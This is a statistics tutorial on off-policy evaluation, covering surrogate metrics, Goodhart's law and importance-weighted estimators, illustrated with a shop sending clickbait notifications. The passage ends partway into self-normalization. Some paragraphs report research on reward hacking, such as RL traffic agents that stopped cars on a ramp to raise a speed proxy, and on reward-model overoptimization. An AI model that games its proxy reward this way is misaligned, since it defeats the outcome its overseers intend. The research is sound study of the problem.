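# Off-policy evaluation and counterfactual validation: testing whether a learned policy keeps its proxy tied to the outcome

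## What does it mean to judge a policy from another policy's records?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well one decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. Hospitals, advertisers, streaming services and online shops keep records of each situation, what the clinician or system did, and what happened next. Suppose an engineer trains a new rule on some of these records and a manager must decide whether to run it. The manager needs to know what would follow from the new rule's choices, but the records only show what followed from the old rule's choices, and the two rules would often have chosen differently.

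One way to evaluate a new system is to split users at random between it and the old one (an A/B test). *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertising system behind the Bing search engine, calls this the simplest way to get an answer but lists several drawbacks. Engineers have to build the change completely before they can test it, an experiment typically takes a couple of months, and a site has limited traffic to divide among experiments. In medicine, a bad trial may harm patients. For these reasons, people want to estimate how a new system will perform before trying it, using data they already have. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) finds that statisticians, computer scientists and economists all work on this problem, but that the statisticians and computer scientists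 are often unaware of each other's results, which may be why most of the basic terms have two or three names.

### Policies and their values

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The logging policy (or behaviour policy) made the recorded decisions. The target policy (or evaluation policy) is the policy we want to evaluate, usually one produced by a learning algorithm. A record's propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave to the recorded action.

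To compare an action taken with actions not taken, statisticians use potential outcomes. For each customer and each action *a* there is a result *Y(a)* that would occur if the system took *a*. Three possible actions mean three potential outcomes, and the record shows one of them. The value of a policy π is then its average result if it made all the decisions, which Kato, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems*, write as

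V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a) ].

In words: take a situation *X*, average the potential outcomes using the policy's own probabilities for the actions, then average over situations.

The formula works for any numerical result, and two results matter here. The outcome is what the organisation cares about. The proxy is a measurable quantity that stands for the outcome and that the learning algorithm was trained to raise. *M(a)* denotes the potential value of the proxy and *Y(a)* still denotes that of the outcome, so every policy has two values, V_M and V_Y. Training pushes up V_M, but the decision to deploy depends on V_Y(target) − V_Y(logging). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call such a difference the retraining effect when a new version of a system replaces the old one, and the deployment effect when no system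 was running before.

Some logs record both the proxy and the outcome. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes records at Pinterest that contain the context of each request, an action drawn uniformly at random from a fixed list, and two results, one of them the "repin". The engineers can therefore estimate how a candidate policy affects each result. If a log records only the proxy, getting from V_M to V_Y requires surrogacy, the condition that the action gives no further information about the outcome once the proxy is known.

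### Three assumptions

Nobody ever observes the full set of potential outcomes, so it takes assumptions to connect them to a log. Uehara and colleagues state three.

Consistency requires that the recorded outcome equal the potential outcome of the action taken and not depend on any other action. It fails when a customer forwards a shop's notification to a friend, because the friend's purchase then depends on what the shop sent the customer. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) find consistency reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but doubtful for feeds with several slots or for social platforms.

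Overlap requires that the logging policy sometimes take every action that the target policy takes, in the same situations. If the logging policy never sent a particular notification, we can't learn what that notification does from records of the others, however many there are. According to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), it is unreasonable to assume that many real systems give every action some chance of being taken, because a service with a large catalogue of films or songs may give only a small percentage of them any chance of appearing.

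Unconfoundedness requires that no unrecorded cause influence both the action and the result. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that in a hospital, the data must contain all the information that clinicians used to choose a treatment. Bottou and colleagues retell a well-known case about kidney stones. A less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of 350 patients and open surgery in 78% of another 350, yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones. Doctors had mostly used surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat, so a log without stone size would favour the wrong treatment. A system satisfies unconfoundedness by construction if it draws its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded situation.

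Uehara and colleagues show that, under the three assumptions together, the value of the target policy equals an average over the logging policy's own records, with each result multiplied by an importance weight. The weight is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by that action's propensity. Given enough records, we can therefore determine the target policy's value. Overlap is the easiest assumption to check, since anyone with both policies' probabilities can compare them. Consistency and unconfoundedness concern how the records were produced, and the records alone are usually not enough to tell whether they hold.

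Kato and colleagues also require that the target policy not depend on the records used to evaluate it, a requirement practitioners often break. A policy trained on a batch of clicks has partly learned that batch's random quirks, so evaluating it on the same batch will make it look better than it is. The usual remedy is to train on one part of the data and evaluate on another, or to evaluate on later data. The Pinterest engineers, for instance, hold back seven days of logs.

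### A shop with three notifications

Suppose a shop sends each customer one of three notifications, A, B or C. It wants purchases (the outcome) but trains its policy on clicks (the proxy), because clicks are plentiful and arrive immediately. To keep the arithmetic short, we also assume that all customers respond to a given notification at the same rates, so the calculation can ignore each customer's situation, and that nobody buys without first clicking.

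| Notification | Logging policy | Target policy | Click rate | Purchase rate | Purchases per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.07 |

C might be a teasing headline that many people open and few act on. An algorithm that sees only clicks will favour it, and the target policy sends it nine times in ten. The values follow directly from the table:

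- clicks under the logging policy: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.135
- clicks under the target policy: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.2825
- purchases under the logging policy: 0.6 × 0.050 + 0.3 × 0.060 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.050
- purchases under the target policy: 0.05 × 0.050 + 0.05 × 0.060 + 0.9 × 0.020 = 0.0235

Under the target policy, clicks more than double and purchases fall by more than half. These are true values, which a real shop would not have. It would have to estimate the target policy's clicks and purchases from the old policy's log.

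### Preserving causal structure

A proxy is useful for choosing policies only if acting on it changes the outcome. Here, a switch of policy preserves causal structure if the outcome changes in the direction, and by roughly the amount, predicted from the change in the proxy. The prediction must be stated before the switch, because otherwise any result could be called roughly the right amount.

The shop could base its expectation on the log, which has 0.050 purchases for every 0.135 clicks, or 0.37 purchases per click. The target policy adds 0.1475 clicks per notification, so at that rate purchases should rise by about 0.055, to 0.105. They fall by 0.0265 instead, so the switch fails on direction, regardless of the amount.

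A more modest policy, which sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, passes. Clicks rise by 0.0125. At 0.37 purchases per click, the predicted gain is 0.0046 purchases, and the true gain is 0.006. The shop, the proxy and the customers are the same in both cases, so whether the relationship between clicks and purchases holds depends on which policy replaces which. It therefore makes little sense to certify clicks as a good proxy for every policy change.

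The 0.37 is an average over the mix of notifications that the logging policy sent, not a fixed property of customers, and it drops to 0.08 under the target policy's mix. Boeken and colleagues describe a related effect in systems that raise an alarm about risk. Staff act on the alarms, the flagged cases turn out well, and a model retrained on the new records predicts low risk for such cases. In both examples, the relation in the data depends partly on the policy in force when the data were collected.

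A correlation in the old records is a much weaker condition than preserved structure. In 10,000 of the shop's records, we would expect 1,350 customers who clicked, of whom 500 bought, and 8,650 who did not click, of whom none bought. The correlation between clicking and buying is 0.58, which most analysts would take as a very good sign for the proxy. Yet the correlation is still positive, at 0.25, after the switch to the target policy has halved sales. The manager wants to compare two policies, and a correlation among customers under a single policy does not make that comparison.

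Correlations in a log can also come from a common cause. Bottou and colleagues found that, on 4,000 Bing result pages, users clicked the second advertisement more often when the system predicted many clicks on the top one (7.5% of pages, against 6.2% when it predicted few). When they split the pages by the predicted clicks on the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups. The most likely explanation, they thought, was that people searching for something to buy clicked more on everything. Placing ordinary advertisements beneath popular ones because of the overall figures would probably have gained nothing.

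The same warning appears in fields that seldom cite each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target in reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest average proxy also has the highest average target, though it adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation. In medical statistics, where a proxy is called a surrogate, VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not in general guarantee that a treatment's effects on the two have the same direction. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises this result. The shop's problem is known in that field as the surrogate paradox, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*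 (2016) defines as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome.

Firms that run many A/B tests can judge a proxy by more than its correlation with the outcome among customers, which is an improvement because each test measures effects on both. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) scores a proxy higher when both effects are statistically significant and point the same way. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026), working at Netflix, uses the covariance of the true effects across experiments. The larger the covariance, other things equal, the more weight the proxy deserves in a decision. Both measures concern interventions, as the working definition does, but they describe past experiments, and a policy trained hard on the proxy may be very different from the changes the firm tested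 before. If the shop's earlier tests had all swapped A for B, clicks would have moved in the same direction as the outcome every time.

### Averages and single cases

The word "counterfactual" refers to two questions in this literature. Bottou and colleagues ask how a system would have performed during the period of data collection had it worked differently. This question is about average performance, which policy value measures. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, ask what would have happened in an individual episode, for example whether a patient who received a drug and survived would have survived without it.

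In the shop example, 6,000 of the 10,000 customers received A, and 300 of those bought. With random sending, the records support an estimate that about 120 of the same 6,000 would have bought if they had received C instead. But the records don't show which 120. All of them could be among the 300 who bought after A, or none could. So for a customer who bought after A, the probability that she would also have bought after C could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and every value in that range fits the records equally well. More records would not narrow the range, because no customer receives both notifications on the same occasion.

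If we also assume that everyone who would buy after C would buy after A, the answer is exactly 0.4. Oberst and Sontag discuss this condition, called monotonicity, and their own extension of it to results with more than two categories. They acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions. They use the method to select episodes for a doctor to review. In a simulation of sepsis care, reviewing these episodes exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that off-policy evaluation had overrated. To decide about the new notifications, the manager needs only the averages, 0.050 against 0.0235, which are the same whichever 120 customers they were.

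## When does a gain in the proxy stop meaning a gain in the outcome?

The shop's correlation of 0.58 comes from 1,350 clicks and 500 purchases among 10,000 customers. Several causal explanations fit these totals equally well but lead to very different forecasts for a policy that raises clicks to 2,825.

A notification may affect purchases only through clicks. A click takes the customer to the product page, where 37% of customers buy, whichever notification they received. In that case, 2,825 clicks lead to about 1,046 purchases, and training on clicks is a good idea.

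Clicks and purchases may instead have a common cause. Perhaps 500 customers had already decided to buy. They click on whatever arrives and would buy even if nothing arrived, while the other 850 clicks come from curiosity. A more enticing notification adds clicks from curiosity, but purchases stay at 500. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length correlates with quality, but picking longer answers does not raise quality.

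The notification may also affect purchases in ways that bypass the click. For example, a misleading headline gets the customer to click but makes her trust the shop less. Effects that bypass the proxy can also be beneficial. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) mentions that smaller school classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores do not fully capture. When a notification has such effects, we can no longer predict purchases from the number of clicks alone.

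If the shop sends notifications at random and records which one each customer received, its log can help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Purchases per click, A | B | C | Purchases per 10,000 under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks carry the whole effect | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1,046 |
| Common cause only | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 500 |
| The shop's true rates | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 235 |

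Every row gives 1,350 clicks and 500 purchases under the logging policy, and therefore the same correlation of 0.58. A common cause can't be the full explanation in this shop, because 5% of customers would then buy after every notification, but only 2% buy after C. So C itself loses sales. It might damage trust, or it might deter customers who would have bought while attracting others who won't. We can't tell which from the log, because no customer received both notifications.

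### Correlation among customers and correlation among actions

A policy chooses which notification to send, but it can't control which recipients of C click. Clicks can therefore guide that choice only if notifications with more clicks also have more purchases. Across the three notifications, weighted by how often the logging policy sent them, average clicks and average purchases have a correlation of −0.69.

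The two correlations have opposite signs because they measure different parts of the same covariance. Among the shop's customers, the covariance of clicking and buying is 0.04325. Differences among customers who received the same notification contribute 0.0437, and differences between notifications contribute −0.00045. A policy can act only on the second part, which is negative and about 1% of the total in size, so an analyst who correlates clicks with purchases customer by customer will miss it almost entirely. As long as only people who click can buy, that customer-level correlation will be positive under any policy, including the target policy, where it is 0.25.

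Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found the same problem in an early systematic study of learned policies, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) in four simulated environments, using nine proxies for the true reward. With five of the proxies, the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable. In one traffic task, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy used average speed instead of commute time. Small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

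Pan and colleagues suspected that such failures might occur only when proxy and true reward are weakly or negatively correlated. They ran two agents 30 times each, one from early in training and the one that had reached the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the second agent but still high, and it was negative only in the task that replaced commute time with speed. Correlation was somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated reward pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. But each correlation was calculated across runs of a single policy, as the shop's 0.58 and 0.25 were, while reward hacking is a difference between policies. Later work defines a correlated proxy relative to a stated reference policy.

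### The forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with the same variance, a candidate that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average on the goal. This happens with any inexact measure, but in this example the selected candidates are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to handle, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. However, *On Goodhart's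 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal correlate negatively among the highest proxy values, where an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and outcome changes outside the observed range. This can happen even if the whole effect on the outcome passes through the proxy. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives the example of the number of songs a listener has liked. More likes might improve retention up to a point but make no difference after a few hundred. *Embedded Agency* compares the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

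Causal Goodhart covers the graphs with a common cause or a second path. In Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest example, a teacher changes the grades, which raises the measure without improving what students learn. They also describe intervening on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. A notification with a second path to purchases fits this description because it influences both clicks and purchases.

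Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A shop that paid its copywriters per click could similarly expect them to game the click count.

Limiting how hard a policy optimizes the proxy helps with some of these problems but not others. A policy that stays within the observed range avoids the extremal form, and weaker selection picks up less noise. But if clicks and purchases are correlated only because they share a cause, raising clicks alone won't raise purchases, even when the increase is small.

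### Surrogacy and the surrogate index

Ross Prentice stated in 1989 that a proxy can stand in for the outcome only if the outcome is independent of the treatment, given the proxy and the recorded situation. Athey and colleagues build on this condition, called surrogacy, for the common case where no single dataset has all the variables. An experiment records treatments and short-term results but ends too early to record the outcome. A second dataset records the short-term results and the outcome but not the treatment.

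From the second dataset, the analyst estimates the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for each value of the proxy and the situation:

μ(m, x) = E[ Y | M = m, X = x ].

She then computes this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups. *M* can be a whole list of short-term results, and in practice it usually is, because a list is more likely to capture the full effect. For a policy π, the same reasoning gives

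V_Y(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) E[ μ(M(a), X) | X ] ].

In words: find out what each action does to the proxy, convert the proxy into a predicted outcome, and average using the policy's probabilities.

The formula is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be unconfounded, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy must hold, and the two datasets must be comparable, meaning that people with the same proxy values in the same situation have the same distribution of outcomes in both.

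In the shop, the index is 0.37 for a customer who clicked and 0 for one who didn't, so the formula gives the same forecast as before for the target policy, 0.105 purchases, when the true value is 0.0235. Surrogacy fails because purchases per click range from 0.50 for A to 0.07 for C. A shop that records notification, click and purchase together can see this in its data, but it doesn't need the index to evaluate A, B and C. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications when treatment and outcome appear only in separate datasets, which is the situation the index was designed for.

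Surrogacy can also fail when the action has no path to the outcome except through the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) explains why, and the common-cause row of the table gives an example. In that row, half of the customers who click after notification A had decided to buy, whereas most who click after C are curious. So among people who clicked, the notification still predicts purchases, although it does not affect whether they buy. The click is a collider, a variable with two causes (here the notification and the intention to buy), and comparing people with the same value of a collider makes its causes look related. Bibaut and colleagues consider this situation very common. For example, streaming subscribers with more free time watch more and cancel less often, so an index fitted to ordinary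 viewing records overestimates how much extra viewing improves retention.

The surrogate index has worked in at least one demanding test. Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment at four California sites with nine years of follow-up. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments for the other three, then estimated Riverside's long-term effect. Using employment, earnings and welfare records from only the first six quarters, they came close to the effect measured with the long-term data, and for average employment the standard error was 35% smaller. That extra precision depends on the method's assumptions, and if surrogacy fails, the narrower interval is centered on a biased estimate.

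### Why a newly trained policy is a hard case

The Riverside test applied the index to a programme that nobody had designed to raise it. A learning algorithm, by contrast, looks for actions with a high predicted outcome. An action's prediction can be high because the action is good or because the index overestimates its outcome, and overestimation becomes more likely for the chosen action as the number of options grows. The shop's index predicts 0.037 purchases for notification A, 0.056 for B and 0.111 for C. The true figures are 0.050, 0.060 and 0.020, so training on this index would select C, the worst of the three.

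A new policy also weakens comparability by changing what a given proxy value means, as in the shop where purchases per click fell. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, describes a case that one participant called "metric gaming". A platform finds in past experiments that engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60 days. It then starts sending notifications every 7 days, which raises 7-day engagement in a way that no past experiment did. Schultzberg reports that one team's changes raised a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. He gives no further figures, but we would expect this result if a bigger button produces likes from which we learn little about the music.

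A proxy can also fail because a policy usually stays in force after the measurement period and keeps influencing the outcome. Job training, by contrast, ends, so its later effects can plausibly run through early employment. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) identify continued exposure to the treatment as a common reason surrogacy fails in online experiments.

Training on an index need not go wrong. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies trained on different measures of revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. A policy trained on a surrogate index performed about as well as one trained on the true 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had low statistical power. It's encouraging that the index did better than the raw short-term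 figures, but this doesn't show whether it would have done so with a much larger set of possible actions.

### The surrogate paradox

If clicking does help sales, the shop's switch to C is an instance of the surrogate paradox, because the new policy raises clicks and clicks raise purchases, yet purchases fall. A harmful second path can cause the paradox, but Bibaut and colleagues describe how it can also occur without one. Suppose a streaming service has 900 loyal subscribers and 100 who are close to cancelling. A new home page gets each loyal subscriber to watch two hours more, which does not affect their subscriptions. Each wavering subscriber watches one hour less, and ten of them leave. The service has lost subscribers even though average viewing rose by 1.7 hours and more viewing never made anyone cancel.

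A surrogate index may or may not catch this. If retention depends only on hours watched, and the waverers are the people who watch little, the index will correctly predict a fall. The misleading figure averaged hours, but the index averages predicted retention, so it reflects the steep loss at the low end. But if the waverers differ from loyal subscribers in some unrecorded way, people with equal viewing hours will have different risks of leaving, and the index can get the sign wrong too. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) also connects the paradox to unrecorded common causes of surrogate and outcome.

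### Repairs to the index

Hung and Chen propose a correction for such common causes. In job training, the unrecorded cause might be ability or motivation, which affects both early employment and later earnings. Their method needs two kinds of indirect evidence about this cause. One is a measurement from before the training, such as a test score, that reflects ability but does not affect the training or early employment. The other is a measurement such as a later survey of confidence in job search, which reflects motivation but does not help predict long-term earnings once early employment and the unrecorded cause are known.

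With both measurements, the analyst looks for a way to predict earnings from early employment and test scores that matches actual earnings, on average, at every level of the survey answers. A prediction that ignored ability, the hidden cause, would be off for some answers, because the answers also reflect ability. She then applies the corrected prediction to the experiment. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the estimates came close to the experimental results in designs where the ordinary index was biased. Hung and Chen still assume that the treatment has no second path to the outcome. No method can estimate such a path when treatment and outcome never appear in the same dataset, so their correction would not help with a headline that damages trust.

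Companies that have run many experiments can also use them to estimate how short-term results affect long-term results. Random assignment in those experiments changed the short-term results for reasons unrelated to free time or intention to buy, so Bibaut and colleagues can estimate this effect by comparing average short-term and long-term results across experimental groups. Economists call this the method of instrumental variables. In its basic form, it too requires that the treatments affect long-term results only through the short-term results, but Bibaut and colleagues extend it to allow some violations of this assumption.

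We can try a simple version on the shop by treating the three notifications as experimental groups. A line fitted to their averages, using the logging policy's weights, has a slope of −0.13 purchases per click. It predicts 0.031 purchases for the target policy. The direction is right, and the prediction is much closer to 0.0235 than the index's 0.105. But for the modest policy that mostly sends B, the line predicts that purchases fall by 0.0016, when they actually rise by 0.006. No single effect per click fits all three notifications, and an analyst with three groups can at least notice this because the averages don't lie on a line.

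*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary surrogacy is badly suited to policies that make a long sequence of decisions. Two policies can pass through identical states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, so no shorter observation could tell them apart. Surrogacy requires every possible policy to have the same expected future after the same beginning. Nam and colleagues require this only of the old policy and the new one.

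For example, suppose that patients who improve within five days keep improving on either of two treatments, and that the new treatment helps more patients improve by then. The researchers run the new policy briefly, learn from old records how early progress relates to the final result, and average the predicted results. In simulations of HIV and sepsis care, the first 10% of the treatment period was enough to tell whether the new policy would do better than the old one. The new policy can take actions that never occur in the old records, as long as the early states they lead to do. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) uses predictions of the same kind to flag bad policies early. The weaker condition may still fail for a policy trained on early results, because such a policy may have reached the same early state at the expense of later ones,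 as an aggressive cancer treatment can.

Hartog and colleagues model whole experiments instead of individual customers. Using 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, they predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its daily effects up to day 20. They fit a regression to the past experiments with the most similar early effects. The method does not require surrogacy to hold for individual customers, but it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the past ones.

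### How online platforms check their proxies

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop worried less about reversals than the theory might suggest. Most agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that published accounts exaggerate the exceptions because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the same metric.

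The listed exceptions include changes to signals of content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments, and they are close to the shop's problem. Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages overloaded with ads had the largest effects. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, time on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. So the 95% figure is good evidence about ordinary product changes, but much weaker evidence about a policy that has learned to send teasing headlines.

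To validate a proxy, participants want at least a few experiments that run long enough to observe the outcome, or holdouts, in which some users stay on the old version. Schultzberg says Spotify often releases a change to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old version for several weeks to measure retention at, say, six weeks. When participants have enough experiments, they generally prefer to use them to learn surrogates. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, methods that used only observational data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

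Comparing short-run and long-run effects across many experiments can mislead analysts. If a treatment group contains unusually active users by chance, both its short-run and its long-run results will look good. Across many small experiments, these chance differences make the two estimated effects correlate even if no treatment did anything, as analysts can confirm by randomly reshuffling the assignments. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half and estimate the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other, so that the two estimates don't share the same chance differences. Another is backtesting, in which a company applies a decision rule to past experiments and checks how the outcome would have fared under the rule's choices. Backtesting judges the proxy by the decisions it leads to and doesn't require a correct causal graph.

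All these checks work best within one class of experiment, and participants warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking change. Teams also tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, so few long experiments test changes as drastic as going from sending C one time in ten to nine times in ten.

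## How can reweighted records estimate a policy that was never run?

The shop's log over-represents some notifications and under-represents others. In 10,000 records, we expect 6,000 customers who received A, 3,000 who received B and 1,000 who received C. The target policy would send A to 500, B to 500 and C to 9,000. We can correct for this by counting each A record as one twelfth of a customer, each B record as one sixth and each C record as nine customers. The 300 purchases after A then count as 25, the 180 after B as 30 and the 20 after C as 180. The total is 235 purchases per 10,000 customers, or 0.0235 per customer, which is the target policy's true value.

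Horvitz and Thompson published this idea in 1952 for samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. When applied to policies, it is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS) because each record's weight has the propensity in its denominator.

### Why the weights work

Write π for the target policy, π₀ for the logging policy and *w* for the importance weight. The estimate from *n* records is

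V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

To see that it is unbiased, take the expected value of one weighted record:

E[ w Y ] = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | X) · (π(a | X) / π₀(a | X)) · Y(a) ] = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a) ] = V(π).

We use all three assumptions here. Consistency lets us replace the recorded result with *Y(a)*. Unconfoundedness lets us use the same average of *Y(a)* for everyone in a given situation, whichever action they received. Overlap lets us cancel π₀, which we can't do for an action with propensity zero.

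The proof assumes nothing about how actions affect results, so it holds for both clicks and purchases and doesn't rely on surrogacy. It does require the true propensities. When nobody recorded them, analysts use estimates instead, and errors in those estimates carry over into the weights.

### How variable the estimate is

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many hypothetical logs, but the manager has only one. Since the records are independent, the variance is

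Var(V̂) = (1/n) ( E[w²Y²] − V(π)² ).

The squared weight causes trouble. A C record has a squared weight of 81, so one more or one fewer purchase among the C records changes the estimate a lot.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, split *n* times this variance into three parts:

E[ w²σ²(X, A) ] + Var( E[ w q(X, A) | X ] ) + E[ Var( w q(X, A) | X ) ],

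where *q* is the average result of an action in a situation and σ² is the variance of results around that average. The first part comes from randomness in the results, the second from differences between situations, and the third from the luck of which actions the logging policy happened to draw. In the shop the second part is zero, because all customers respond alike. For purchases the other two are 0.159 and 0.003, so nearly all the uncertainty is about who buys. For clicks they are 1.70 and 0.65, and more than a quarter of the variance comes from the number of C notifications that happened to go out.

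We can also judge the weights on their own. Their average is 1, as the proof shows if we set every result to 1. For a single situation, their variance is therefore

Var(w) = Σₐ π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)² = Σₐ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a).

The last expression is the definition of the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, written χ²(π ‖ π₀). With several situations, we average it over them. *Deep Importance Sampling based on Regression for Model Inversion and Emulation* (2020) gives the same derivation for continuous distributions. So the spread of the weights is a distance between the two policies, and anyone with both policies' probabilities can calculate it before looking at a single result. In the shop it is

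0.55²/0.6 + 0.25²/0.3 + 0.8²/0.1 = 0.50 + 0.21 + 6.40 = 7.11.

Nine tenths of the divergence comes from C, which the logging policy seldom sent.

### Effective sample size

The divergence gives a rule of thumb for how much information is left after weighting. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe the effective sample size as the number of draws from the target distribution that would estimate the result equally well. In our case these draws are records made by the target policy itself. The usual approximation is

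n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀)),

which analysts compute from the log as (Σw)² / Σw². For the shop, it gives 1/8.11, so 12.3% of the sample is effective, and 10,000 records are worth about 1,233.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that with n records and weights rescaled to add up to one, the mean squared error for any result between −1 and 1 is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A log much larger than 1 + χ² is therefore large enough. They also show that, under some conditions, a much smaller log will very probably give a badly wrong estimate for at least one such result. *Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the chi-squared divergence but exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common distance between distributions. A policy change with a modest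 Kullback-Leibler divergence can therefore need a very large log.

The rule of thumb gives the same answer whatever we are estimating, but Elvira and colleagues point out that the same weighted sample can work well for one quantity and disastrously for another. They also criticize the formula because its derivation relies on several approximations and its result can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. In the shop, the formula does reasonably well. The 10,000 logged records estimate purchases about as precisely as 1,415 records from the target policy would, and clicks about as precisely as 862 would.

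### Ten thousand records or five hundred

The manager wants to know how purchases would change if the target policy replaced the old one. The old policy's value is the plain average of the results, so the estimated change is the average of (w − 1)Y. With 10,000 records, the estimated change in purchases is −0.0265, give or take 0.008 (1.96 standard errors), so the loss is clear even though the target policy has never run.

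With 500 records, the same calculation estimates the change in purchases at −0.0265 ± 0.036, an interval that includes zero and even a fair-sized gain. The estimated change in clicks is 0.1475 ± 0.123, which still looks significant. A manager with this log would see a significant gain in the proxy and no significant loss in the outcome, and might well approve a policy that halves sales. These are typical estimates, and any one log will differ. Typically, the rise in clicks becomes significant at about 350 records and the fall in purchases only at about 900, because clicks are more plentiful than purchases.

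Even the margin of 0.036 overstates how much we know, because it assumes the estimate is normally distributed. We expect 50 C records among the 500, and one purchase among those 50. Each purchase after C moves the estimated change by 0.016. In 37% of logs this size, no customer buys after C. With typical results for A and B, the estimate is then −0.0425, and a standard error calculated from the log gives a margin of only 0.017, because the log contains no example of the event that causes most of the uncertainty. In about 8% of logs, three or more customers buy after C, and with the same results for A and B the estimated change is positive.

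Before reading the interval, it helps to count the purchases with large weights. If there are only one or two, no formula based on the log's own variance is very reliable.

### Accepting some bias

The simplest modification, self-normalization, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

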